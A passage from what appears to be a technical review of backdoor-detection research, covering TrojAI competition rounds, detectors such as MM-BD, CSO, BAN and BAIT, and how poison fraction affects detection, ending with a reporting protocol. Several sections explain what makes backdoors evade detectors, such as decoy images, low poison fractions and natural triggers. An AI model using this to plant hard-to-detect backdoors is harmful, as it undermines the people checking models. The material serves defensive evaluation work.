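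In round 8, detection accuracy was 14 points lower for phrase triggers than for single-word triggers, the only other type. Triggers inserted in the passage that the model had to read were also hard to detect, with an accuracy of 74%. But word triggers can be harder to detect than other types. In round 7, detectors missed more than half of the models with "word1" triggers, while they caught 78% of those with character triggers and 91% of those with the remaining types.

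The lowest accuracy for any text trigger was in round 9, where detectors caught only 32% of about 17 models with "NERPhrase" triggers, apparently phrases used in the task of labelling names. They caught 66% of about 24 models with "ScPhrase" triggers, apparently the equivalent for judging sentiment. Most other trigger settings did not affect accuracy in that round.

The misclassification triggers in round 10 made a model give an object the wrong label. Detectors caught 67% of the models with these triggers and 93% of the other backdoored models. The share of validation data with triggers had no effect on detection accuracy in that round.

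### Whole-image filters and multiple triggers

In round 11, detectors did best on backdoors triggered by a filter over the whole image. Their accuracy on backdoored models without any filter triggers was more than 20% lower. Polygons and filters that covered only part of the image were difficult to detect. Reese and colleagues suggest that changing the whole image may evade detection less effectively than a subtle local change.

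This seems to contradict the fact that such filters make trigger inversion difficult, but not every detector uses trigger inversion. At least one of the six teams in this analysis, ICSI, had worked on detectors that examine the statistics of a model's weights. These detectors don't need to reconstruct the trigger, so whether it is compact may not affect them.

In round 4, models with only one trigger were harder for the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team's detectors, with a shift in accuracy of 8.1%.

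A separate analysis of rounds 4 and 6 supports this. It combined each team's best detector and applied Tetrad, a program that searches data for likely causes, to the backdoored models. In those rounds, models with two triggers were easier to detect than models with one. In round 11, however, the number of triggers had no effect.

The separate analysis also linked adversarial training to detection in both rounds, but in the decision trees, the method of adversarial training made no difference to detection in round 6. The possible links identified with Tetrad depend on its assumptions, and the analysts proposed testing the adversarial training result on new models.

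### When the trigger settings made no difference

Triggers that are difficult for one detector can be easy for another. In round 13, on object detection, only Perspecta-PurdueRutgers met the normal requirements, with an average ROC AUC of 0.90. Its detectors were sensitive to only one trigger setting, the semantic label.

Reese and colleagues then relaxed the requirements to include detectors from two weaker teams, with average ROC AUCs of 0.76 and 0.72. Trigger settings did affect these detectors. Both teams' detectors were more sensitive to triggers with a small minimum area. ICSI's detectors were also sensitive to grey polygons and to polygons with few sides, while the other team's, TrinitySRITrojAI's, were more stable when the polygon had a texture. Across all properties, the weaker teams' detectors were about three times as sensitive as the best team's.

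Trigger settings made no difference in round 15 either, but the model's architecture did. Detectors judged 94% of MobileBERT models correctly, compared with 74% of TinyRoBERTa models and 82% of models with the third architecture. This was unusual, because architecture and training data had little effect in many other rounds.

### Number of classes and training settings

Reese and colleagues' summary of consistent findings includes the number of classes, the training settings and the model's own accuracy, but not the poison fraction.

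In several rounds, detectors were less accurate on models with few classes, possibly because a detector that looks for one unusual class has fewer normal classes to compare it with. In round 11, accuracy was 76% for models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% for those with more. In round 13, it was 73% for models with fewer than six classes and 83% for those with six or more. In round 4, however, one of the two teams analysed was more sensitive to a low number of classes and the other to a high number, which Reese and colleagues attribute to the teams' methods.

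The effect of training length also changed between rounds. Models trained for fewer epochs were harder to judge in round 4 but easier in rounds 6, 10 and 13. The difference was especially large in round 10, where accuracy was 94% for models trained for fewer than four epochs and 75% for the rest.

These properties make it harder to find an effect of the poison fraction. The fraction can influence how long training takes and how accurately the trained model responds to triggers. If a tree can predict a detector's mistakes from those results, it may rely less on the fraction itself. The fraction could then get a low Shapley value even though it helped cause the mistakes.

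### Why low fractions did not stand out

TrojAI's early image rounds probably had few models with a within-class fraction below 5%, and later rounds set high cut-offs for their "low" groups. These groups included models with up to about 3,100 poisoned examples in round 8 and up to 15,000 in round 19. A detector could fail completely at 50 poisoned examples without affecting any of these comparisons.

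The test team also set an inclusion threshold, the minimum accuracy and ASR a model needed to enter a round. According to the leftover-models page of NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, some leftover models had failed to meet this threshold and others were extras. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 leftover models and 19,264 released ones, but don't say how many had failed because of a weak backdoor.

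This threshold can hide an effect of low poison fractions. Suppose half of the models with 1% poison never learn the trigger properly, and the test team leaves them out. The remaining half learned it despite the small amount of poison, so their backdoors may be about as strong as those in heavily poisoned models. A model detector may then be equally accurate on both groups.

The choice of detectors has a similar effect, because a detector that misses many backdoors at low poison fractions gets a lower ROC AUC and is less likely to qualify for the analysis. In Round 13, for example, the trigger settings that made almost no difference to the best team's results did affect those of weaker teams.

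NIST lists the poison fraction among the "uncontrolled but recorded" factors in round 2, and other properties varied at the same time. The apparent effect of an uncontrolled factor can be misleading, as happened with fog and rain. In round 4, models trained with little fog or rain appeared harder to judge, but Reese and colleagues warned that the values were badly unbalanced. When the test team controlled both factors in round 11, the pattern reversed, with accuracy of about 84% for models with more fog and 87% for those with less.

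### Reinforcement learning and large language models

The later rounds provide little evidence about how the amount of poison affected detection accuracy. Reese and colleagues report no result on this for the rounds that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to act in a simulated environment. In round 16, the decision trees had an F1 score of only 53%, which is too low to draw conclusions from. The detectors had an average ROC AUC of 0.99, so they may have made too few mistakes for the trees to learn from.

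Some trigger settings seemed to affect accuracy in the other two of these rounds that were analysed. In round 23, the trigger was a pattern of coloured walls, and accuracy on one pattern was 29%. But only one model had that pattern, so the figure means that 5 of 17 detectors judged that model correctly. In round 24, the trigger was the way other objects moved around a simulated vehicle, and accuracy was 95% or 82% depending on the position of one of these objects.

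Reese and colleagues did not analyse either of the detection rounds on large language models. Round 20 was too small, with 12 test models and 16 properties. Round 26 had 136 test models, but every detector had an ROC AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0, which is worse than the cross-entropy from assigning every model a probability of 0.5.

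## Detecting weakly planted backdoors in finished models

A low poison fraction can affect a model detector only through the trained network. Each poisoned example moves the weights slightly towards giving the trigger more influence over the output. With fewer such examples, the weights may end up closer to those of a clean network, and the trigger may raise the target label's probability by less, either of which leaves a weaker signal to detect.

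This weakening may not lower ASR, because ASR measures only how often the model predicts the target label on triggered inputs. A trigger that gives the target label a probability of 60% and one that gives it 99.99% both count as successes. A backdoor can therefore become harder to detect while its ASR stays close to 100%.

### The distance between the normal and the backdoored task

*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), by TrojAI's team at Indiana University, develops a theory of how detectable a backdoor can be. It defines a task as a probability distribution over inputs and their labels. A clean model learns the normal task, while a backdoored model learns a task that also includes triggered inputs with the attacker's label. The distance between the two tasks is the largest difference between the probabilities they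 assign to the same set of input-label pairs. It is 0 for identical tasks and 1 for tasks that share no input-label pairs.

Reese and colleagues present a later version of the theory, in which four quantities control the distance.

| Quantity | Meaning | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | The share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger works | A trigger that works on more classes, or still works when slightly altered |
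| β | How common triggered inputs are in the backdoored task, relative to the same inputs without the trigger in the normal task | More poison |
| κ | How many times rarer triggered inputs are in the normal task than the same inputs without the trigger | A less natural trigger |
| Δ | How much the outputs for triggered inputs differ between the tasks | A more confident wrong label |

If triggered inputs are at least as common in the backdoored task as in the normal one, the distance lies between two limits:

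(β/*Z* − (1 − Δ)/κ) × *B* ≤ distance ≤ (β/*Z*) × *B*

Here *Z* = 1 + (β − 1/κ) × *B*, a correction that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Z* is close to 1 when there is little poison.

The formula is simplest for a trigger that never occurs in ordinary data, such as a bright pixel in a corner that is always dark. Then 1/κ is zero, the two limits are equal, and the distance equals the poison fraction. Adding 50 poisoned copies to the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 gives a distance of 0.001, and adding 5,000 gives 0.091.

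A more natural trigger can reduce the distance further. Tang and colleagues estimate that κ is about 400 for a BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10. According to the formula, that could lower the distance by less than 3% if the attacker poisons 500 images from one class, but by about a quarter if the attacker poisons only 50.

However, this is a distance between two sets of data, and a model detector has access to neither. A classifier estimates how likely each label is for a given input, not how common the input is. A network trained with 50 poisoned images and another trained with 5,000 could learn the same trigger equally well and respond to it in the same way, although the distances differ almost a hundredfold.

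Tang and colleagues use several mathematical results to relate the finished model to the distance. One gives a minimum difference between the weights of the clean and backdoored models, and this minimum grows with the distance. A small distance therefore allows the weights to be similar but doesn't guarantee it. These results assume well-trained models and set β to its lowest allowed value, 1/κ.

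The later version comes closer to what a detector can observe. Reese and colleagues include side effects in β, which are inputs without a trigger on which the backdoored model disagrees with clean models. They also say that *B* increases when altered triggers still work. Less poison might reduce both the side effects and the number of altered triggers that work, leaving a detector fewer unusual responses to find.

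Tang and colleagues didn't test this experimentally. They ran all their detection tests at β = 0.1 and varied only the attack. They define detectability as the accuracy of the best available detector, and individual detectors can do much worse. The Input-aware attack was about as far from the normal task as BadNets, but on CIFAR-10 the ABS detector was right only 59% of the time against Input-aware, compared with 100% against BadNets.

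### Searching for an unusually large margin

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector that relies on a model's outputs, needs no clean images and makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like. It uses the network's logits, the scores the network computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. The margin of a class is its logit minus the largest logit of any other class.

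For each class, MM-BD starts from 30 images of random noise, adjusts their pixels to make the margin as large as possible, and keeps the largest margin it finds. The resulting image doesn't have to look like anything recognizable. If one class can reach a far larger margin than the others, it is probably the attacker's target.

A simplified network shows why a backdoor could have this effect. Suppose each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the network classifies every training image with a margin of at least τ. For a clean stop sign, the speed-limit logit is then at least τ below the stop logit. Once the attacker adds the trigger, the speed-limit logit must be at least τ above the stop logit. The trigger alone must therefore shift the difference by at least 2τ.

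This argument doesn't depend on how many images the attacker poisoned, but it requires the network to fit the poisoned images as confidently as the clean ones. A weakly planted backdoor may not meet that condition. The argument also gives only a minimum margin for the target class and doesn't rule out equally large margins for clean classes. Wang and colleagues expect an unusual margin only when the attack has a high enough ASR.

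They illustrate the effect of the poison count with a toy network that sorts points on a plane into three classes, with 500 training points per class. Adding 10 poisoned points gave an attack success rate of 92%, and adding 100 gave 99%. The target class had an unusually large margin in both cases, but the margin stood out more with 100.

To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, MM-BD fits a bell-like curve with a longer right tail (a gamma distribution) to the margins of the other classes. It then calculates

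*p* = 1 − *H*(largest margin)^(*K* − 1)

where *K* is the number of classes and *H* gives the share of the fitted curve below a value. MM-BD reports a backdoor if *p* is below 0.05. With ten classes, the largest margin has to exceed about 99.4% of the fitted curve, so a modest increase in the target's margin is not enough.

### Suppressing a class's ordinary features

A clean class with very distinctive features can also have a large margin. Such a class may cause a false alarm in a clean model, or make the target class of a backdoored model look normal by comparison. This matters most when the poison fraction is low, because the trigger then adds less to the target's margin.

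*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) addresses this with a modification called CSO. CSO uses a few clean images per class, normally ten, to learn a mask over the output of the last convolutional layer that keeps the activations the network needs to recognise that class. The network should be able to classify the images from the activations the mask keeps, but not from those it removes.

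CSO then changes what MM-BD searches for. Instead of the largest margin, it maximises

margin − λ × similarity

The similarity term measures how closely the candidate image's activations match the class's ordinary features. It is an average cosine similarity, with negative values counted as zero, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With this penalty, ordinary features can no longer produce a large margin for a clean class, but the trigger can still produce one for the target class.

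Yang and colleagues motivate CSO with a linear classifier. When the search for each class is restricted to directions perpendicular to all of that class's clean training images, the score falls to zero for clean classes but stays positive for the target class. This assumes that at least one direction perpendicular to the target class's clean images remains for the trigger. There may be no such direction in CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 pixel values and each class has 5,000 images. The case for CSO therefore depends on its experimental results.

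### Detection at low and high poison fractions

To make their main tests difficult, Yang and colleagues looked for the lowest poison fraction that gave each attack an ASR of roughly 90%. They later repeated four of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. A detection counts only if the detector also names the correct target class.

| Attack | Low fraction | ASR at low fraction | MM-BD, low fraction | MM-BD with CSO, low fraction | MM-BD, 10% | MM-BD with CSO, 10% |
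|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 5% | 84% | 90% | 88% | 98% | 96% |
| Input-aware | 5% | 92% | 76% | 84% | 88% | 96% |
| LC | 5% | 89% | 30% | 76% | 78% | 100% |
| BPP | 1% | 99.6% | 0% | 36% | 66% | 88% |

Both detectors did better at 10% on all four attacks. BPP is the most informative case. MM-BD missed it every time even though its ASR was already 99.6%, so a failed attack can't explain the misses.

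The LC result may be partly due to an extreme setting. At a poison fraction of 10%, this clean-label attack poisons every image of the target class, which could make that class's margin unusual for reasons that don't apply to other attacks.

MM-BD can still detect some backdoors at low poison fractions. With 0.1% of the images poisoned, it detected BadNets 82% of the time, and 92% of the time with CSO. When 0.5% of the images were poisoned, both versions always detected a single-pixel trigger and a faint chessboard pattern. The type of attack therefore matters at least as much as the fraction, as it does for data detectors.

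CSO also reduced false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 models from 14% to 4%. But each percentage comes from only ten models, each tested five times with different random starts, so the two-point difference on WaNet is one run out of 50.

The same penalty can be added to other detectors. It raised Neural Cleanse's detection rate for WaNet from 26% to 54% and for Input-aware from 44% to 74%, but that version still flagged 30% of clean models. On a vision transformer, MM-BD with CSO detected 78% of BadNets backdoors, compared with 42% for plain MM-BD.

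Yang and colleagues say that earlier papers reported better results partly because they used much higher poison fractions. The detector UNICORN had a reported detection rate of 95% for BadNets at a 5% poison fraction, but only 54% in their test at 0.1%. For another detector, BTI-DBF, the rate fell from 100% to 72%.

The poison fraction is unlikely to be the only reason for these drops. When Xu and colleagues tested BTI-DBF on BadNets with 5% of the data poisoned, it found only 5 of 20 backdoored models. In the test at 0.1%, its threshold was so low that it flagged every clean model too. With a stricter threshold, it detected 12% of the backdoored models and still flagged 60% of the clean ones.

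### When more triggered images make detection harder

Adding decoys, which are correctly labelled images that carry the trigger, can make a backdoor harder to detect even though more training images then contain the trigger. Yang and colleagues relabelled triggered images from one source class, equal to 0.1% of CIFAR-10, and varied the number of decoys from other classes.

| Decoys, as a share of the dataset | 0% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
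|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on the source class | 92% | 94% | 92% | 87% | 89% |
| Success on other classes | 54% | 29% | 25% | 12% | 12% |
| Detection rate, MM-BD with CSO | 96% | 76% | 70% | 62% | 46% |

The share of training images with a trigger quadrupled from the first column to the last, but the detection rate fell by half. The attack success rate on the source class hardly changed. The decoys mainly stopped the trigger from working on other classes, where the attacker didn't need it.

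This agrees with the Indiana theory, in which a trigger that works on fewer inputs brings the backdoored task closer to the normal one. If the poison fraction includes decoys, the experiment also seems to show that more poison makes detection harder.

### How BAN's signal grows with the poison fraction

BAN detects backdoors with the same error-causing weight changes it uses to remove them. It also learns a mask that divides the activations before the final layer into ordinary features and the rest. BAN then runs the altered network using only the remaining features. If the network gives most images the same label, BAN reports a backdoor.

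Xu and colleagues measured how clearly the mask separated the features in BadNets models trained at different poison fractions. They fed each group of features into the final layer and calculated the classification loss on clean images. A high loss for the remaining features indicates a backdoor, because trigger features should lead to the wrong label.

| Poison fraction | ASR | Loss from ordinary features | Loss from remaining features |
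|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.7% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.35 | 2.06 |
| 20% | 100% | 0.44 | 2.43 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.62 | 3.13 |
| 40% | 100% | 0.67 | 3.51 |

As the poison fraction rose from 1% to 40%, the loss from the remaining features grew about twentyfold, while the attack success rate rose by little more than one percentage point. At 1%, these features classified clean images better than the supposedly ordinary ones did, so the mask had not isolated the backdoor.

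A loss near 2.3 is hard to interpret. With ten classes, a network that gives every label the same probability has this loss, which can happen simply because the mask has left almost no features in the second group. The losses at 30% and 40% are well above 2.3, which requires the network to favour wrong labels, so they are stronger evidence of backdoor features than the losses at 10% and 20%.

At a 5% poison fraction, BAN detected all 20 ResNet18 models backdoored with BadNets and flagged no clean models, even though the signal in the features was weak. The altered weights probably provided additional evidence. Xu and colleagues don't report a detection rate for BadNets at 1%.

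Their results also suggest why newer detectors can miss simple attacks. FeatureRE and UNICORN, which look for strong backdoor features inside the network, found 14 and 18 of the 20 BadNets models. The older Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small patch in the image, found all 20 but none of the Input-aware or BPP models, so neither approach was better for every attack.

### How inclusion thresholds remove weak backdoors

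An inclusion threshold for ASR also indirectly filters out low poison fractions. When Tang and colleagues planted BadNets in one source class of CIFAR-10, ASR was above 99% with 500 or 250 poisoned images, but fell to 69% with 50 and 39% with 25. A benchmark that required an ASR of at least 95% would accept only the first two models, so its lowest poison fraction would be 0.5%, even though its builders had tried 0.05%.

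Some threshold is useful because it excludes models whose triggers never work, but a strict one also excludes backdoors that an attacker could use.

Reese and colleagues point out that a low ASR may be enough when many people use a model or an attacker can try the trigger many times. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 97%.

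Benchmarks can also miss difficult backdoors if they use a narrow range of training settings. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found that detectors were often less accurate on backdoors planted outside the default settings.

The TrojAI test team used rejected models left over from two rounds to find out whether detectors built for strong backdoors also worked on weak ones. NIST warns that some leftover models might be poorly trained and unfit for their stated purpose.

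### Weak backdoors in question answering

The first test used round 15, in which models answered questions about a text. The round included a backdoored model only if its F1 score was above 0.75 both on clean questions and on questions with a trigger. F1 measures how closely an answer matches the expected one, on a scale from 0 to 1. For questions with a trigger, the expected answer was the attacker's.

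The test team selected rejected models that had an F1 above 0.75 on clean questions but below 0.75 on triggered ones. Most had an F1 between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered questions, and none exceeded 0.6. These backdoors were clearly weaker than those in the original test set.

The team then ran every detector submitted by March 2024 and measured how well it separated the weakly backdoored models from the clean models in the original test set. The median drop in ROC AUC was less than 0.05. Reese and colleagues found this somewhat surprising and concluded that the detectors had not overfitted to strong backdoors.

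The detectors may have picked up traces that poisoning left in the weights even when the trigger rarely worked. But they may also have responded to other differences between the two groups. The backdoored models were rejects, whereas the clean ones had met the round's requirements, and slightly more of the rejects had low scores on clean questions. A detector sensitive to poor training could separate the groups without finding a backdoor.

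The median also includes poor detectors, and a detector already performing near chance had little accuracy to lose. This probably doesn't fully explain the result, since Reese and colleagues found no strong relationship between a detector's original ROC AUC and the size of its drop.

### Weak backdoors in large language models

Detectors performed less consistently in the April 2024 round on large language models. Backdoored models in that round could have several triggers, and each trigger had to have an ASR above 95%. The models also had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

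For the second experiment, the test team kept the MMLU requirement and selected models in which every trigger had an ASR below 95%. Only 12 models qualified. Neither this set nor the original test set could include a model with one strong trigger and one weak trigger.

Reese and colleagues report that the best detector from each of four teams had a perfect ROC AUC of 1.0 on the original test set. On the weaker backdoors, the four detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of random guessing.

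BAIT, a detector that won this round, shows how a weak backdoor could cause such a failure. It tries each possible first word or word fragment of the attacker's output and checks whether the model then continues with unusually high confidence. In a separate evaluation, its developers classified a model as backdoored if the resulting score exceeded 0.9. A model that has only partly learned the attacker's text may continue it with less confidence and score below that threshold. Reese and colleagues don't identify which of the four detectors did worst, so this is only a possible explanation of the result.

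The experiment shows that a perfect score on strong backdoors doesn't guarantee success on weak ones, but 12 models are too few to measure the drop in performance precisely. If the comparison used 12 weakly backdoored models and 6 clean ones (about the number of clean models in the original test set), a detector that guessed at random would get an ROC AUC between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 in 95% of tests. Moving one backdoored model from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the score by 0.08.

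The two rounds also define weak backdoors differently. A language model with an ASR of 94% would count as weak, while the question-answering models mostly had a triggered F1 below 0.4, so the larger drop in the language-model round doesn't show that its backdoors were weaker. The rounds also used different models and detectors, either of which could have caused the difference in the drops.

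## What a result at one poison fraction hides and how to report a range

A score at a 5% poison fraction measures a detector's performance only at that fraction. It doesn't show at what lower fraction the detector starts to fail, or whether the backdoor would still work there. A detector that scores worse than another at 5% might do better at 0.5%.

Detection results can change a lot over a narrow range of poison fractions or trigger strengths. In *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested activation clustering and SCAn on CIFAR-10. The average ROC AUC fell from 0.98 to about 0.7 when they cut the poison fraction from 5% to 1% or halved the trigger strength.

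### Two detectors whose results cross

In the invented example below, a tester runs one attack on a dataset of 50,000 images and sets both detectors to a false positive rate of 5%.

| Poison fraction | Poisoned images | ASR without a defence | Poison found by detector A | Poison found by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 30% | 6% | 38% |
| 0.3% | 150 | 90% | 12% | 76% |
| 1% | 500 | 97% | 55% | 92% |
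| 3% | 1,500 | 99% | 94% | 91% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 100% | 99% | 74% |

A paper that tested only at 10% would show A ahead by 25 percentage points, while testing only at 1% would show B ahead by 37 points, and at 3% the two would look about equal.

Suppose the tester counts a backdoor as working if its ASR is at least 50%, and a detector as successful if it finds at least 90% of the poison. Detector A then misses a working backdoor at 0.3% and 1%, so an attacker can safely plant 150 to 500 images. Detector B misses one at 0.3% and again at 10%. Both detectors fail at 0.1%, where the trigger usually fails too. But an attacker who can retry may accept an ASR of 30%, so the tester should state the ASR cut-off.

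The detection floor is the lowest poison fraction at which a detector reaches a stated true positive rate at a stated false positive rate. With the requirements above, it is 3% for A and 1% for B. These are the lowest tested fractions that pass, so A's true floor could be anywhere between 1% and 3%. One more test at about 1.7%, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, would halve that gap. The floor does not reflect B's failure at 10%, so a tester should also report any higher fractions at which a detector fails again.

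A detector that finds 90% of the poisoned images leaves more of them in the dataset when the poison fraction is higher. At a poison fraction of 1%, it misses 50 images, which in this example give an ASR of 30%. At 10%, it misses 500, enough for an ASR of 97% if the missed images are as effective as the rest. A defender who plans to delete the flagged images and retrain therefore needs to know how many poisoned images remain.

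The ranking of two defences can also change with the poison fraction in real results. Abad and colleagues measured the average ASR that remained on CIFAR-100 after each of several defences. CBD, which acts during training, left a lower ASR than NAD, which repairs a finished model, at poison fractions of 0.5% (30% against 32%) and 5% (13% against 21%). NAD left a lower ASR at 1% (33% against 46%) and 20% (25% against 38%). Some of these reversals may be due to chance, and the averages at 5% and 20% exclude the study's clean-label attack.

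### The same detector with rarer poison

Precision is the share of flagged items that are really poisoned. It depends on the poison fraction *p* as well as on the detector:

precision = (TPR × *p*) / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

If a detector's true positive rate (TPR) stays at 90% and its false positive rate (FPR) at 5%, its precision falls from 67% at a poison fraction of 10% to 1.8% at 0.1%. In a dataset of 50,000 images, the lower fraction is 50 poisoned images, of which the detector finds 45. To keep its precision at 67%, it could flag only about 22 clean images, an FPR of 0.045%.

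Published results for PSBD, the dropout-based detector, show the same effect. Li and colleagues report that it found every BadNets image in CIFAR-10 at a poison fraction of 10%, with a false positive rate of 10.4%. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also found every poisoned image at 1%, with a false positive rate of 11.3%. The false positive rates are almost the same, but precision works out to 52% at a poison fraction of 10% and only 8% at 1%.

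How much this matters depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. A defender who checks each one by hand would have to look at about 6,100 images to find 500 poisoned ones. Deleting every flagged image instead would remove about a tenth of the clean data, which may be acceptable.

A model detector's precision depends on the share of models that have a backdoor. About half of the models in TrojAI had one, so a detector that flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones would have a precision of 95% there. If only one model in a hundred had a backdoor, the same rates would give a precision of 15%, whatever fraction of the training data the attacker had poisoned.

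### A reporting protocol

The following seven items would let readers see where a detector fails and judge how certain the result is.

1. Test at fractions spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, such as 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%, and include a dataset with no poison. On CIFAR-10, going from 0.1% to 1% adds 450 poisoned images and can turn a failed attack into a reliable one. Going from 9.1% to 10% adds the same number and usually changes little. The unpoisoned dataset shows what the detector does when there is nothing to find, which Abad and colleagues found most defence papers do not discuss.

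2. Give the poison count and the within-class fraction beside the poison fraction. Fifty poisoned images make up 1% of a class with 5,000 clean images but a third of a class with 100. *RPP* (2026), a study of datasets with classes of unequal size, reports that attacks on such data succeed with little poison and that existing detectors do much worse. Decoys need a separate count.

3. Report ASR for every attack at every fraction. At a poison fraction of 0.1%, Zhang and colleagues found an average true positive rate below 60% and an average ASR of 31.8% over their attacks. They conclude that the poison was hard to find because the backdoors had not fully formed. But an average of about 30% over ten attacks could also come from three that always work and seven that never do, and a defender would want to know whether the detectors missed those three.

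4. Compare detectors at the same false positive rate. In the BadNets test in *SCR*, PSBD found 100% of the poison with a false positive rate of 11.3%, while another detector, AGPD, found 71% and flagged almost no clean images. These figures don't show which one ranks images better. Qi and colleagues define the detection problem in a way that avoids this, as finding as much poison as possible within a false positive budget. At low fractions the budget should be small, since even 1% of CIFAR-10 is about 500 clean images. A detector that returns a list instead of scores can't be adjusted this way, so the tester has to report both of its rates.

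5. Also report the result at a threshold that the method sets without knowing the poison fraction. A tester can fix the false positive rate exactly only by knowing which images are clean, and a defender does not know that. *SCR* gave SPECTRE both the target class and the number of poisoned images, so SPECTRE's results there come from easier conditions than a defender would face.

6. Repeat the whole process several times, choosing new images to poison and training a new network each time. Abad and colleagues ran BadNets ten times on CIFAR-100 at a poison fraction of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the remaining ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. The papers on PSBD and SCR each average ten runs and leave out the spread because it was small. Readers would still benefit from seeing it at the lowest fractions, where a single image can be worth two percentage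 points.

7. Base the margin of error on the number of independently trained models. In the tests of CSO by Yang and colleagues, each detection rate comes from 50 trials on ten models. If a detector succeeds in 80% of the trials, treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of 67% to 89%. With ten models as the sample size, the interval is 49% to 94%. Even a detector that catches all ten could have a true detection rate as low as 69%.

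The threshold in SCR shows why testers should measure false positives instead of relying on the rate a method aims for. SCR reconstructs each image's activations as a mixture of those of clean images from the same class. It then looks for a difference between the original and the reconstruction that many images in the class share, and scores each image by how far it lies in that direction. To set a threshold, it scores the clean images in the same way and calculates

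threshold = mean + *t* × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/*m*)

Here *m* is the number of clean images in the class and *t* comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty of a small sample. With 30 clean images and a target of 1% false positives, the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

But when Yang, Huang and colleagues applied this rule to every class, SCR flagged 47% to 63% of the clean images, depending on the dataset. SCR had chosen its direction to fit the images under inspection, so these scored higher than the separate clean images used to set the threshold. It avoids most of these errors by first checking which classes have an unusually strong shared difference and flagging images only in those. With this step, its average false positive rate was below 2%, and it flagged nothing in the three unpoisoned datasets.

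Since a backdoor can weaken while its ASR stays close to 100%, testers may want a second measure of its strength. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the trigger changed the activations of the two neurons that responded most to it. Across several attacks, detectors and poison fractions from 0.5% to 5%, this measure correlated with ROC AUC at 0.71, so it accounted for about half of the variation in ROC AUC. Testers who know the trigger can calculate the measure with little computation.

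### The cost in training runs

A full sweep of 12 attacks at five poison fractions, with ten runs of each combination, requires training 600 networks on poisoned data and perhaps ten on clean data. A test at a single fraction requires 130 in total. These figures are for one dataset and one architecture, and a detector that changes how the network is trained, such as confusion training, requires further runs.

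Abad and colleagues count 2,798 successful experiments, which took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. At that rate, 610 runs would take about 37 days and 130 runs about 8. These estimates are rough because the average covers both tiny MNIST images and ImageNet, and some defences take much longer than others. Including preparation and failed runs, the study used up a year's computing allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer.

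A tester can answer most of the same questions with a smaller sweep, running all 12 attacks ten times at 1% and three of them five times at each of the other four fractions. With ten clean runs, that makes 190 networks, less than a third of the full sweep. BadNets, Blended and an attack with decoys would be reasonable choices for the three because they pose different problems for detectors. The tester could identify a detector that works only on heavily poisoned data, but would not learn how the other nine attacks behave at fractions other than 1%.

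Testers can reduce the number of runs further by choosing the fractions one at a time. If a detector succeeds at 1% and fails at 0.1%, the next run should be at about 0.3%, since tests at 3% and 10% would not help find the lowest fraction at which it succeeds. Those tests would still be needed to check whether the detector fails again at high fractions. Testers who need only the five fractions in BackdoorBench can download its models instead of training their own.

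### What recent papers report

Six works presented or posted in 2025 and 2026 illustrate current practice. Four are about detectors: SCR, CSO, PSBD and a method by Zhang and colleagues that trains the network to respond more strongly to the trigger. PSBD and Zhang and colleagues' method first appeared online in 2024, before their conference publication. The other two are about defences that act during training. One presents Zhu and colleagues' decoy-shortcut method. The other, Zhao and Wressnegger's *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, is a set of conference slides on a method that trains only on images it classifies as clean and informative.

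| Work | Fractions behind the main results | Other fractions |
|---|---|---|
| *SCR* | 1% to 5% on CIFAR-10, 0.1% to 5% on CIFAR-100, 0.2% to 5% on Tiny ImageNet | 5% and 10% for six attacks, in an appendix |
| Yang and colleagues (CSO) | 0.1% to 5% on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack | 10% for some attacks, in an appendix |
| Li and colleagues (PSBD) | 10% for six of seven attacks | 5%, in an appendix |
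| Zhang and colleagues | 5% | 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, as averages in a figure in the main text |
| Zhu and colleagues | 10%, or half the target class for two clean-label attacks | 1% to 50%, in an appendix |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | 5% by default | None in the slides |

Six works are too few to say how common each practice is, but they show that an appendix can hold either the easier or the harder tests. The main results for SCR and CSO include low fractions, and the appendices add higher ones. For most attacks, the PSBD paper reports results below 10% only in an appendix. Only Zhang and colleagues plot detection against the poison fraction in the main text, and their plot averages over all the attacks.

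Papers also differ on what counts as a "low" poison fraction. Li and colleagues say that attackers most often adapt to a detector by using a low poison fraction, but they test this adaptation at 5%. Zhang and colleagues treat attacks with fractions of 1% or less as weak. In the wider survey by Abad and colleagues, only about 5% of defence papers used a fraction of 0.5%, while 10% used a fraction of 20%.

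The main tables for SCR and CSO use different poison fractions for different attacks, partly because some attacks need more poison to work. For example, *SCR* reports CIFAR-10 results for BadNets at 1% and SSBA at 5%. This makes each test realistic, but a reader can't tell whether a detector did better on SSBA because of the trigger or because there was five times as much poison. SCR's main comparison also includes only attacks with an ASR above 80%, so it has no results for weaker backdoors.

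### The case for a common default

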